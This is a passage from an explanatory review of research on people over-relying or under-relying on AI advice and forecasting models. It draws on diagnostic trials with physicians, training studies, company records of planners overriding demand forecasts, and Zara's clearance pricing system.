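People can also rely too much on AI when judging rare events. von Felten and colleagues asked 46 participants, none of them doctors, to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's advice. One version of the AI was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. Its bias and the participants' own tendency to overlook the rarity of dengue reinforced each other. When the AI was trained on balanced data, participants got better over time at relying on it appropriately. The study was small and didn't test experts, but a planner could make the same mistake with a model that keeps predicting a rare supplier failure.

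The experiments give employers some idea of which error to look for. The planning examples are invented.

| Situation | Error to expect | Example in a planning team |
|---|---|---|
| The model has just made an obvious mistake, particularly if people call it AI | Under-reliance | After one bad week, a planner overrides every tea forecast for a month |
| The mistake shows only across many cases | Over-reliance | Nobody notices that coffee forecasts are 5% too high all year |
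| The model agrees with the person's wrong first guess | Over-reliance on the model that agrees, and rejection of better advice | A planner ignores a second forecast that happens to be right |
| The person is experienced | Under-reliance | A senior planner replaces good forecasts with their own |
| The event is rare | Over-reliance on warnings | A planner builds up stock at every predicted supplier failure |

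A planner can make several of these errors in one morning. They might override a sound tea forecast because last week's was wrong, then accept a coffee forecast even though the model's coffee forecasts have been too high since January. Telling the planner to trust the model more would help with the first error but make the second more likely.

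## Trials of training and of aids to judgement

Most trials of ways to reduce over-reliance and under-reliance on AI predictions have involved doctors and students, because researchers can write cases for them with known right answers. Some trials test training, and others test aids to judgement, such as a coloured light beside each recommendation. An aid can help even an untrained person, but only while it is in place.

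### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual resources.

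The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. The marking scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave physicians points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The markers did not know which group a physician was in.

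| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the whole drop occurred in those three, the physicians' scores fell by about 28 points on each. But some physicians may have noticed an error and then distrusted good advice in another case, which would be under-reliance. An overall score can't separate that from over-reliance on the wrong advice.

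A good model would also be wrong in far fewer than half of cases. Staff might then catch a smaller share of its errors, because people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the problem, but not whether it reduced it. The trial would have needed a group of untrained physicians to measure that. If untrained physicians also lost 14 points to the same errors, the course prevented none of the damage, but if they lost 25, it prevented nearly half.

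Qazi and colleagues showed in a trial that bad advice from an AI harms physicians' diagnoses. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study medical diagnosis, object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who hears a wrong diagnosis from a colleague, for example, may also stop looking for the right one. The trial can't show that physicians defer to a machine in particular, because nobody in it received the same errors from a person or a textbook.

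The objection is right about the term "automation bias", but the errors are no less harmful to patients. A model can also repeat a mistake to every physician who asks about a similar case, while a colleague's mistake usually reaches fewer people. The objection matters most for course content. If people handle wrong suggestions badly whoever makes them, lessons on how language models work will leave much of the problem unaddressed. Practice in checking suggestions against the patient's symptoms would probably help more.

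### What trained physicians gain from a model

A hospital that banned language models because of the preceding trial would probably lose more than it gained. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the same team randomly assigned 60 physicians trained to use language models to work with or without one, and 58 finished. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The difference after adjustment was 27.5 percentage points. Both groups spent about the same time on each case.

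The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. The physicians did not use some of its good advice, so trained physicians can rely on a model too little as well as too much.

The training may not account for all of the 27.5-point gain, because the physicians in Pakistan had much more room to improve than those in an earlier trial that found almost no gain. In the earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without one, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. In Pakistan, physicians working without AI scored only 42.6%.

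A better tool can also produce a gain without a long course. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the cases and scoring from Goh and colleagues' trial. They gave 70 American clinicians a customised version of GPT-4 that listed where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The clinicians were given a brief demonstration and a reminder that the system could be wrong. They scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% without AI. The tool may not explain the whole gain, since only 8% of these clinicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

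### A traffic light for each case

Since training had not solved the problem, the Pakistani team tried adding an aid in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received recommendations that contained serious errors in three of the cases. The trial's registration required participants to have at least ten hours of structured training, including hands-on practice.

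One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give the physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the aid probably helped, but the true gain could be small.

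The trial can't show which cue was responsible, because the same physicians saw both. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several aids, gives some reason to think it was the light. Showing the AI's confidence in each case helped people follow it when it was right and depart from it when it was wrong. A planner who knows that a model is right 90% of the time can't tell from that which forecasts are wrong, and showing the AI's past performance in the study probably led people to rely on it more, even when it was wrong.

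The light can be wrong too. A green light beside a bad recommendation encourages over-reliance, and a red one beside a good recommendation encourages under-reliance. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a physician without the light catches four of them. With the light, the physician stops checking anything green but catches every error marked red. The number of errors that get through then depends on the light:

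| | Errors the light marks red | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No light | – | 6 |
| Good light | 8 | 2 |
| Poor light | 3 | 7 |

The poor light does more harm than no light. It correctly identifies three errors, but the physician would have caught four by checking everything.

The planted errors probably made the light look better than it would be in a hospital. ChatGPT's original answer was presumably sound in most of those cases, so three similar models had a good chance of detecting the altered answer. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the case may be difficult for all four models. They may also have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

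A planning team could easily build a light with this flaw. If three forecasting models learn from the same sales records and none has data on next week's promotion, all three may predict about 1,000 cases of iced tea. Their agreement would turn the light green in the week when the planner needs to check the forecast. Before installing a light, the employer should test it on mistakes its own model has made and count how many get a green light.

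### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

Many AI-literacy courses consist mainly of general facts about AI and its limits. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short course of this kind on 36 Estonian high school students. One group read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other also read about how it works, its limits and how to use it wisely, which took about three and a half minutes longer. Both groups then attempted eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, four of which were wrong.

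| | Introduction only | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 56% | 49% |
| Accepted right suggestions | 81% | 63% |
| Gap | 25 points | 14 points |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the rise in under-reliance in the second row, from 19% to 37%, was statistically significant. The text made the students more suspicious but no better at spotting mistakes. They still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so anyone judging the text by their feedback would have thought it had succeeded.

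The study was small, and a few minutes of reading is weak training. Puppart and Aru also cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a short text did reduce over-reliance. That text gave people a specific warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. A warning like this at least gives people a way to decide which outputs to doubt.

Simply urging people to be sceptical of AI advice does not seem to help. Peters and Scharlau, at the German research centre TRR 318, had people classify images with advice from an AI that became less accurate during the experiment. Encouraging distrust did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

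Some trials of general instruction don't measure reliance. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues analysed data from 592 Australian adults, some of whom saw an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. The materials made people less willing to ask riskier questions. But the main outcome was what people intended to ask, which doesn't show whether they could recognise a bad answer.

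### Practising on cases

Practice may work better than reading because people have to make a judgement and then see how it turned out. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. After an explanation of how language models work and fail, the pupils discussed faulty answers as a class. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer from a chatbot, tried it, judged the result and improved the prompt.

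Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 who had attended and 40 who had not, solved science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Those who had attended accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. They also accepted slightly fewer of the complete ones (74.4% against 79.2%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. When they accepted an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final scores were modestly higher.

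This is more encouraging than the result from Estonia, especially since the workshop had not used the science problems. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The pupils were also mostly judging questions to put to a chatbot, which is different from judging a sales forecast, where a planner can't ask follow-up questions.

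The pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes did not reliably predict their behaviour, so a questionnaire would have been a poor substitute for the test.

### Meeting failures during training

Staff can practise with an AI that sometimes fails, as pilots practise engine failures in a simulator. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in an experiment published in 2008. Participants ran a simulated industrial process with help from an automated system that diagnosed faults. Some received wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest were only told that these might occur. Those who had received them checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not always thoroughly enough.

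What people learn depends on the failures they meet. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid raised no alarm during two of the ten faults in training.

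In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures in training. When the aid next missed a fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned nearly as much from one failure in the test as the second had from training, but failing to notice that fault in a real spacecraft could have been fatal.

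The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had experienced silent failures did no better than the others, because they had learned to watch for missing alarms but not to question the aid's diagnoses. A planner who practises finding missing promotions may likewise be no better at noticing that the model's prediction for a new flavour is wrong.

Experiencing an aid's wrong diagnosis in practice does seem to make people less likely to follow a later one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students. All had passed a test of finding faults by hand and had been warned to check every diagnosis. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 who had already seen one followed it (4.5%), compared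 with 9 of the other 44 (20.4%).

A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is right in that some errors survive training, but too pessimistic if it means that training can't reduce them, because Reichenbach and colleagues found a large reduction. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in their experiment, five had looked at all the information they needed to reject it, but most of those five seem not to have taken it in. Requiring planners to open the sales history before approving a forecast would not help a planner who looks at it without taking it in.

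Both spacecraft experiments measured only over-reliance, which is a serious gap because seeing a model fail may also cause algorithm aversion. The spacecraft students could resolve their suspicions by checking each diagnosis against tank levels and gas flows, but a planner can't check a forecast against sales that haven't happened yet. If the practice failures have no recognisable cause, the planner may learn only to distrust the model. Trainers should therefore use failures with visible signs, such as a missing promotion, and mix them with sound forecasts that look odd.

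### Learning where a particular model fails

Model-specific onboarding teaches people the strengths and weaknesses of the model they will use. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues tested a version in which software looked for patterns in a model's errors, described them in words and taught them to users. The training made people more accurate at an image task with an AI's help, but not at answering exam questions with the language model GPT-3.5.

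Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They measured how useful a pattern would be to teach in two ways:

> Coverage = the model's errors that fit the pattern / all of the model's errors

> Error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern / right outputs that fit the pattern

In the earlier planning example, the model made 20 errors in 1,000 forecasts, and 15 of them were among the 100 products with missing promotions. "Check products with missing promotions" has a coverage of 15/20, or 75%, and an error ratio of 15/85, or about 0.18. For the other 900 products, the error ratio is 5/895, or about 0.006. The pattern is worth teaching because it covers most of the errors and its error ratio is about 30 times that of the other products. "Check everything" has a coverage of 100% but doesn't help a planner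 choose which forecasts to check.

Stringham and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did have patterns worth teaching, but the software used in 2023 described such patterns poorly. They also questioned how the earlier study had measured success. Someone may correctly recognise that the model is likely to be wrong about statistics but still answer incorrectly because they don't know any statistics.

The researchers therefore taught 20 people the same descriptions and tested whether they could predict when the model would fail. Eighteen improved. On general facts, their accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87%. But it fell in four subjects, including machine learning (from 50% to 8%) and moral scenarios (from 64% to 12%). People seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A planner who learns that a model forecasts promotions poorly could similarly start changing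 forecasts for every product with a price cut.

The study had no untrained group, and people answered the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students and friends of the researchers. The study is still useful evidence that people can learn a model's weaknesses, but an employer would need to test whether this knowledge leads to better decisions.

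### Answering before seeing the AI

An employer can also make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This should make them think about the case and give them an answer to compare with the AI's. Clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming a judgement became more likely to defer to it, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Researchers call designs that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing".

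Cognitive forcing, such as withholding the AI's answer or asking for a first judgement, doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which these methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The methods did particularly badly with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people an employer most wants to slow down.

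Everett and colleagues randomly assigned sessions of clinicians to answer before or after seeing the AI. Those who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%. This difference could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

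Seeing a good adviser's answer first can help because deferring to it is often correct. The AI alone scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than either group. People who have to answer first may defer less to good advice as well as bad.

In this trial, the order also affected the AI's answers. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently but didn't always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the clinician went first and 3% when the AI went first. Clinicians who went first were therefore partly getting their own opinion back, which an employer can avoid by having the AI produce its answer before it receives the person's. An ordinary sales forecast doesn't have this problem, because the model never receives the planner's guess.

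First answers are also useful as a record. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy did not change, so reported influence did not indicate whether the AI had helped. Without the first rankings, the teachers would have seen only a higher average and missed the 26 students whom the AI had misled.

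### How long the effects last

Employers usually want training to last for months, but researchers mostly test people on the same day.

| Training | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Time until the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text (Puppart and Aru) | No significant change | Higher | Same session |
| Workshop with practice (Clerc and colleagues) | Lower | No significant change | Two days |
| Early wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Lower | Not measured | Up to two hours |
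| A model's known weaknesses (Stringham and colleagues) | Better prediction of failures overall, worse in four subjects | Not measured separately | Same session |

Reichenbach and colleagues followed some of their students while the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses in a row. Students who had seen the aid fail early on checked more of the necessary information than those who had not (97% against 92%) for the whole two hours, even as their trust in the aid partly recovered. This is a good sign, but the effect may not last through the thousands of sound forecasts a planner might see between courses.

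The benefit of an aid may not last after it is removed. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a four-week study, people judged claims more accurately with an AI's help, but their accuracy without it declined. Qazi and colleagues' traffic light could similarly improve decisions while it is on the screen without teaching physicians to recognise a bad recommendation.

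None of this evidence supports a particular interval for refresher courses. Yearly courses are common, but a year could be too long for a skill that fades within weeks and unnecessarily short for one that planners practise every day. An employer could check how well the skill lasts by giving planners a short set of test forecasts straight after the course and a different set of similar difficulty three months later.

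Lessons about a particular model can also go out of date. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five weaknesses worth teaching for GPT-3.5 but only one for the newer GPT-4o. Someone who had learned all five and then switched to GPT-4o would probably have rejected many correct answers. An employer should therefore check the course material whenever the model changes, even if the last course was recent.

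## Company records of planners changing forecasts

A course on overriding forecasts should focus on the mistakes planners make at work. Many companies can find these mistakes in their own records, because their software stores the model's forecast, the planner's final figure and the actual sales.

### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the change in forecast error produced by one step of a process, such as a planner's override:

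> Forecast value added = error before the step − error after the step

A positive result means the step made the forecast more accurate. In the first iced tea example, the model predicted 1,000 cases, the planner's order implied 1,300 and customers bought 1,250. The model's error was 250/1,250, or 20% of sales, and the planner's was 4%, so the result was +16 percentage points. Suppose the model predicts 1,000 again the following week, the planner raises this to 1,100 on a hunch, and customers buy 1,000. The result for that week is −10 points. Over both weeks, the model's average error is 10% and the planner's is 7%, so the average result of +3 points hides the bad change.

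*FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) also compares the software's forecast with a naive forecast, which assumes that next month's sales will equal this month's. In one example, the naive forecast has an average error of 50%. The software reduces this to 40%, but the planners' changes raise it to 42%. Gilliland warns that a difference this small can be due to chance.

Company records are good for finding patterns, such as whether planners do better when they lower a forecast than when they raise it. They can't fully show what would have happened without the change, because the company acted on the changed forecast. If a planner lowers a forecast too far and the product sells out, the sales records leave out the unmet demand, so the planner appears to have been right. Measuring the effect on profit requires an experiment. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports one at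 a spare-parts chain, where letting staff override the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

Ranking planners by value added is also risky because, as Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out in *Phorecaster365*, managers may give the hardest cases to particular people. A team's best forecaster may have its worst record if they handle only new flavours.

*A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024), which began as a critique on the website of the software company Lokad, argues that the measure can't separate insight from luck. If a planner raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales go up, something else may have caused the rise. This objection holds for any one change, but is much weaker for an average over several hundred. Doherty's objection that the measure ignores money is stronger, since a small error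 on an expensive product can cost more than a large one on a cheap product.

### Four British companies

In the best-known study of such records, Fildes, Goodwin and two colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a food company, a pharmaceutical company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer, all based in Britain. They also interviewed the forecasters and watched the meetings at which managers approved changes.

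*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the companies changed 75% of their forecasts on average, but this figure fits only the three manufacturers. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same study, reports that the manufacturers changed 63%, 92% and 61% of their forecasts, and the retailer between 8% and 14%. The retailer supplied most of the records, so the share for all four companies was only 19%.

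At the manufacturers, the changes lowered the average error by 3.6 percentage points. The working paper's figures show how differently upward and downward changes turned out:

| Direction of change | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

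Downward changes reduced the mean error by about 20 points, and upward changes increased it by more than 10. But the median error fell in both groups, so much of that increase came from a minority of very bad upward changes.

Percentage errors also make downward changes look better than they are. If sales are 100, a forecast of zero has an error of 100%, but a forecast of 300 has an error of 200%. A planner who lowers forecasts therefore avoids the largest percentage errors. The medians depend much less on extreme errors, and downward changes look better on them too, but by a smaller margin.

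Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning upward changes would have increased the manufacturers' gain from 3.6 points to over 20. The higher figure covers only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts they changed, the gain would have been about 9 points, still more than twice the actual gain. A ban would be unwise, however, because planners need to raise forecasts when they know about a promotion that the model does not account for.

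Large changes went in the right direction more often than small ones. The 2006 working paper splits the changes at the median size. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger ones went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners tend to make a large change only when they have a good reason, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong.

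*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the journal version of the study, reports that small changes often damaged accuracy. However, when the researchers tested a rule that cancelled the smallest half of changes, it did not make forecasts more accurate overall. Small changes mainly waste time. The pharmaceutical company's 17 forecast meetings a month took up about 80 hours of managers' time.

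The software at all four companies was poor. It used simple statistical methods, mostly versions of exponential smoothing, which predicts sales from an average of past sales that gives recent ones more weight. Nobody had tuned these methods to the companies' data. At the food company and the retailer, the naive forecast compared well with the software's. Planners therefore had easy errors to correct, and they might not have improved a good model's forecasts.

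### A retailer that called its stock targets forecasts

When the retailer's planners raised forecasts, the mean error rose from 32% to 65%, and 83% of those changes were too large or in the wrong direction.

The researchers found that the planners often weren't trying to predict sales. A planner who saw a forecast of 500 units might enter 550 because that would be enough on all but the busiest days. The planner had chosen a stock level and entered it as a forecast, so comparing it with actual sales was unfair.

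The newsvendor rule can justify stocking more than the forecast, but only after someone compares the cost of a shortage with the cost of a surplus. The retailer had never decided how often it was willing to run out, and had not checked whether the planners' changes left it with too much stock or too little. Other managers could also mistake 550 for expected sales and plan around it.

The retailer first needed to tell these planners which number it wanted. A forecasting course would not have solved that problem, though a manager who saw only the error figures might have sent them on one. The planners also had to allow for promotions and set a safety margin in a single step, and Fildes and Goodwin argue that people judge better when they take such tasks one at a time.

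### Do planners still help when the model is better?

Forecasting software has improved a lot since then. Doherty cites the M5 competition, in which entrants predicted Walmart's sales. The 50 best methods all used machine learning. If planners mainly helped by correcting crude software, better models should leave them less to correct.

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines 30 million AI forecasts for a large European grocer in 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day. Planners changed about 5% of them, and only half of the changes made the forecast more accurate, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the German university where two of the researchers worked. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy.

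With the better model, large upward changes, such as doubling the AI's forecast, were still common and often inaccurate, while large downward changes were still rarer and generally more accurate.

The grocer's planners may have changed few forecasts because they lacked time rather than because they trusted the AI. The British retailer's planners also left most forecasts alone, even though their software was crude, because four people had more than 26,000 forecasts to get through each week.

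The grocer's planners often adjusted forecasts for weather or a discount that the AI had already included. But when they had information that the AI lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, their chance of improving the forecast could exceed 70%. Private information is therefore still useful when the model improves, but planners have fewer good reasons to intervene.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a broader analysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies, is less encouraging about how well planners use such information. Their changes improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. There was weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. A talk on this research, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based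 forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), includes a large error in the previous forecast among the prompts for a change. The grocer's 70% applies only to certain cases, so both findings can be true if most changes rest on something other than private information.

Company records are much better evidence that upward changes do worse than downward ones than they are of how much planners improve forecasts. Planners did worse with upward changes whether the forecasts came from crude software or AI. But the evidence that planners add nothing on average to AI forecasts comes mainly from one grocer using a 2019 model.

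### Are planners wrong about the direction or the size?

van der Staak, Basten and colleagues (2025), in *Light-touch forecasting*, examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were good at judging whether a forecast should go up or down, and at judging how far to lower it. They were poor at judging how far to raise it. This seems to contradict the four-company study, in which more than a third of the manufacturers' upward changes went in the wrong direction.

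Of every 100 upward changes at the manufacturers, about 34 were in the wrong direction, 32 were in the right direction but too large, and 34 were in the right direction but too small. The forecasts that planners chose to raise had typically been 9.8% too low, and afterwards they were typically 9.4% too high. As a group, the planners picked the right forecasts to raise but raised them about twice as much as they should have.

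Bad luck also explains some changes in the wrong direction. Suppose a model predicts sales of 1,000 cases with a standard deviation of 100, and a planner learns of an event that will add 50 on average. Raising the forecast to 1,050 is the right decision, but sales will still fall below 1,000 about 31% of the time. A similar problem affects AI systems that researchers are building to take over this job, such as the language-model agents in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026). *JudgeCast* (2026) describes a system that sometimes moved forecasts the wrong way or changed already accurate ones, even though similar past cases generally supported the change.

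At the manufacturers, an upward change in the wrong direction raised the error by an average of 44 points, while one that overshot raised it by only 8. Direction therefore mattered more there than the light-touch study suggests. But a change in the wrong direction can only do that much harm if it is large, so smaller upward changes would limit both kinds of damage.

Software could scale down planners' increases automatically. If sales have risen by only 120 cases on average when planners added 300, the software could apply only 40% of the next increase. The four-company study tested a similar statistical correction on forecasts held back for that purpose. For the manufacturers' upward changes, the correction cut the mean error from 42.5% to 32.9%, although the unadjusted forecasts did about as well, at 32.3%. Halving every upward change reduced the error to 38.1%.

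Van der Staak and colleagues developed a method that relies on planners for what they do well and involves them as little as possible. It was about as accurate as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it cut planning time by 38%.

Employers may still need to train planners to make better upward changes, even if they can correct those changes for bias, because the correction may stop working once planners know about it. The 2006 working paper warns that planners may make less effort, or exaggerate their changes to cancel out the correction. The 2025 study of value added found that correcting for bias worked, but it applied the correction to old forecasts, so planners had no chance to react. If the correction shrinks every upward change by the same proportion, it also weakens the well-founded ones.

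### Zara's clearance sales

Managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, departed from recommended prices rather than forecasts. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines a system that predicted demand during clearance sales and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 trial in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara let managers overrule it but expected that they would follow it because their pay depended on revenue.

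In the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61.0% of the system's price recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46.4%. When managers didn't follow a recommendation, they usually set a lower price, often after the system had recommended no change.

Before the system arrived, managers had cut prices whenever stock looked likely to outlast the sale. This helps clear the shelves, but a shop can sometimes earn more by keeping prices up and leaving some stock unsold. The managers seem to have kept following their old rule. They were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the system's recommendation for each extra week that stock was likely to last. The new screen may have encouraged this, because it copied the old reports and displayed stock levels prominently.

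In 2011 Zara added a measure of revenue to the screen, which made no clear difference to how often franchise managers followed the system. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops. It rose by about 15 points among the quarter who had followed the system least and fell by about 5 among the quarter who had followed it most.

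Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call these results preliminary, because Zara changed every manager's screen at the same time instead of choosing some managers at random. The managers used for comparison had helped design the changes, so they may have been affected too.

A price is also harder to judge than a forecast. A company can compare an unused forecast with sales, but it can't observe how many dresses it would have sold at a price it never charged. The 2008 trial suggests that following the system more often increased revenue on average. It doesn't show which of the managers' departures from the system's prices were mistakes, and a few may have reflected local knowledge.

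Like the British retailer's planners, Zara's managers were partly pursuing a different goal from the one their employer was measuring. Before teaching staff when to override a system, an employer should check that they know what the system is designed to achieve.

### Habits that training would have to change

Tinkering is the easiest habit to find in the records. Fildes and Goodwin suspected that planners made some tiny changes just to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in meetings tend to change more of the early forecasts, then let later ones through as they tire. Employers sometimes cause the tinkering. Gilliland describes how the mattress company Tempur-Pedic stopped making salespeople change every forecast and instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer. This led them to make fewer frivolous changes. Training would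 not have helped much while the company required a change to every forecast.

Optimistic changes to forecasts do more harm than pessimistic ones. Planners hear about promotions from colleagues in sales and marketing, who are enthusiastic about them. Van den Broeke, De Baets and colleagues (2019), in *Judgmental forecast adjustments over different time horizons*, analysed over 307,200 changes from eight businesses. Planners made more changes as the time of sale approached, and these were larger and more often upward. Even these late changes could make the forecast worse, although planners should know more by then.

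The four-company study checked whether promotions had worked a month later than planners expected and found no sign that they had. When a manufacturer's planners had moved a forecast the wrong way and then raised the next one, the second change was wrong 43% of the time. Planners would probably learn more from looking up the results of similar promotions than from a general warning about optimism.

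Planners also habitually find a reason for every bump in a sales graph. Fildes and Goodwin describe a forecaster who says sales rose because customers stocked up before a price increase, and that customers didn't do so the year before because interest rates were high. Either explanation could be true, but someone who can explain any movement will always have a reason to change the forecast. Some companies also gave their software only the last six months of sales, which made it harder to distinguish real patterns from random ones.

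McKinley and colleagues recommend training that helps managers understand their own biases, but that alone may not be enough. The 2006 working paper cites a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making needless changes while a display showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Planners probably need to practice leaving forecasts alone, using graphs in which some movements are random, without being told which.

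Planners also count the same event twice, as the grocer's planners did with discounts. This can happen even if the model doesn't account for the event. If the sales team reports that a promotion will add 200 cases and the marketing team reports that a price cut will add 250, a planner may add 450 without realising that both mean the same offer. Such mistakes would have been easier to spot if the four British companies had separated their information by source and estimated each effect, but none of them did.

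An employer can't tell which of these habits its planners have unless it records why they change forecasts. In a survey of 149 forecasters by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. Three had software with space for notes, yet the forecasters couldn't use their notes to explain their past changes. They also couldn't reliably see on their screens whether those changes had helped, so they had learned less from years of experience than they could have.

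## Field experiments on letting staff override

A company can run an experiment to find out what it would have earned if it had ignored a planner's changes, which it can't learn from its records. Suppose a planner wants to send 200 shops more iced tea than the model recommends. The company follows the planner in 100 of the shops, chosen at random, and the model in the other 100. A large difference in profit between the two groups is probably due to the override.

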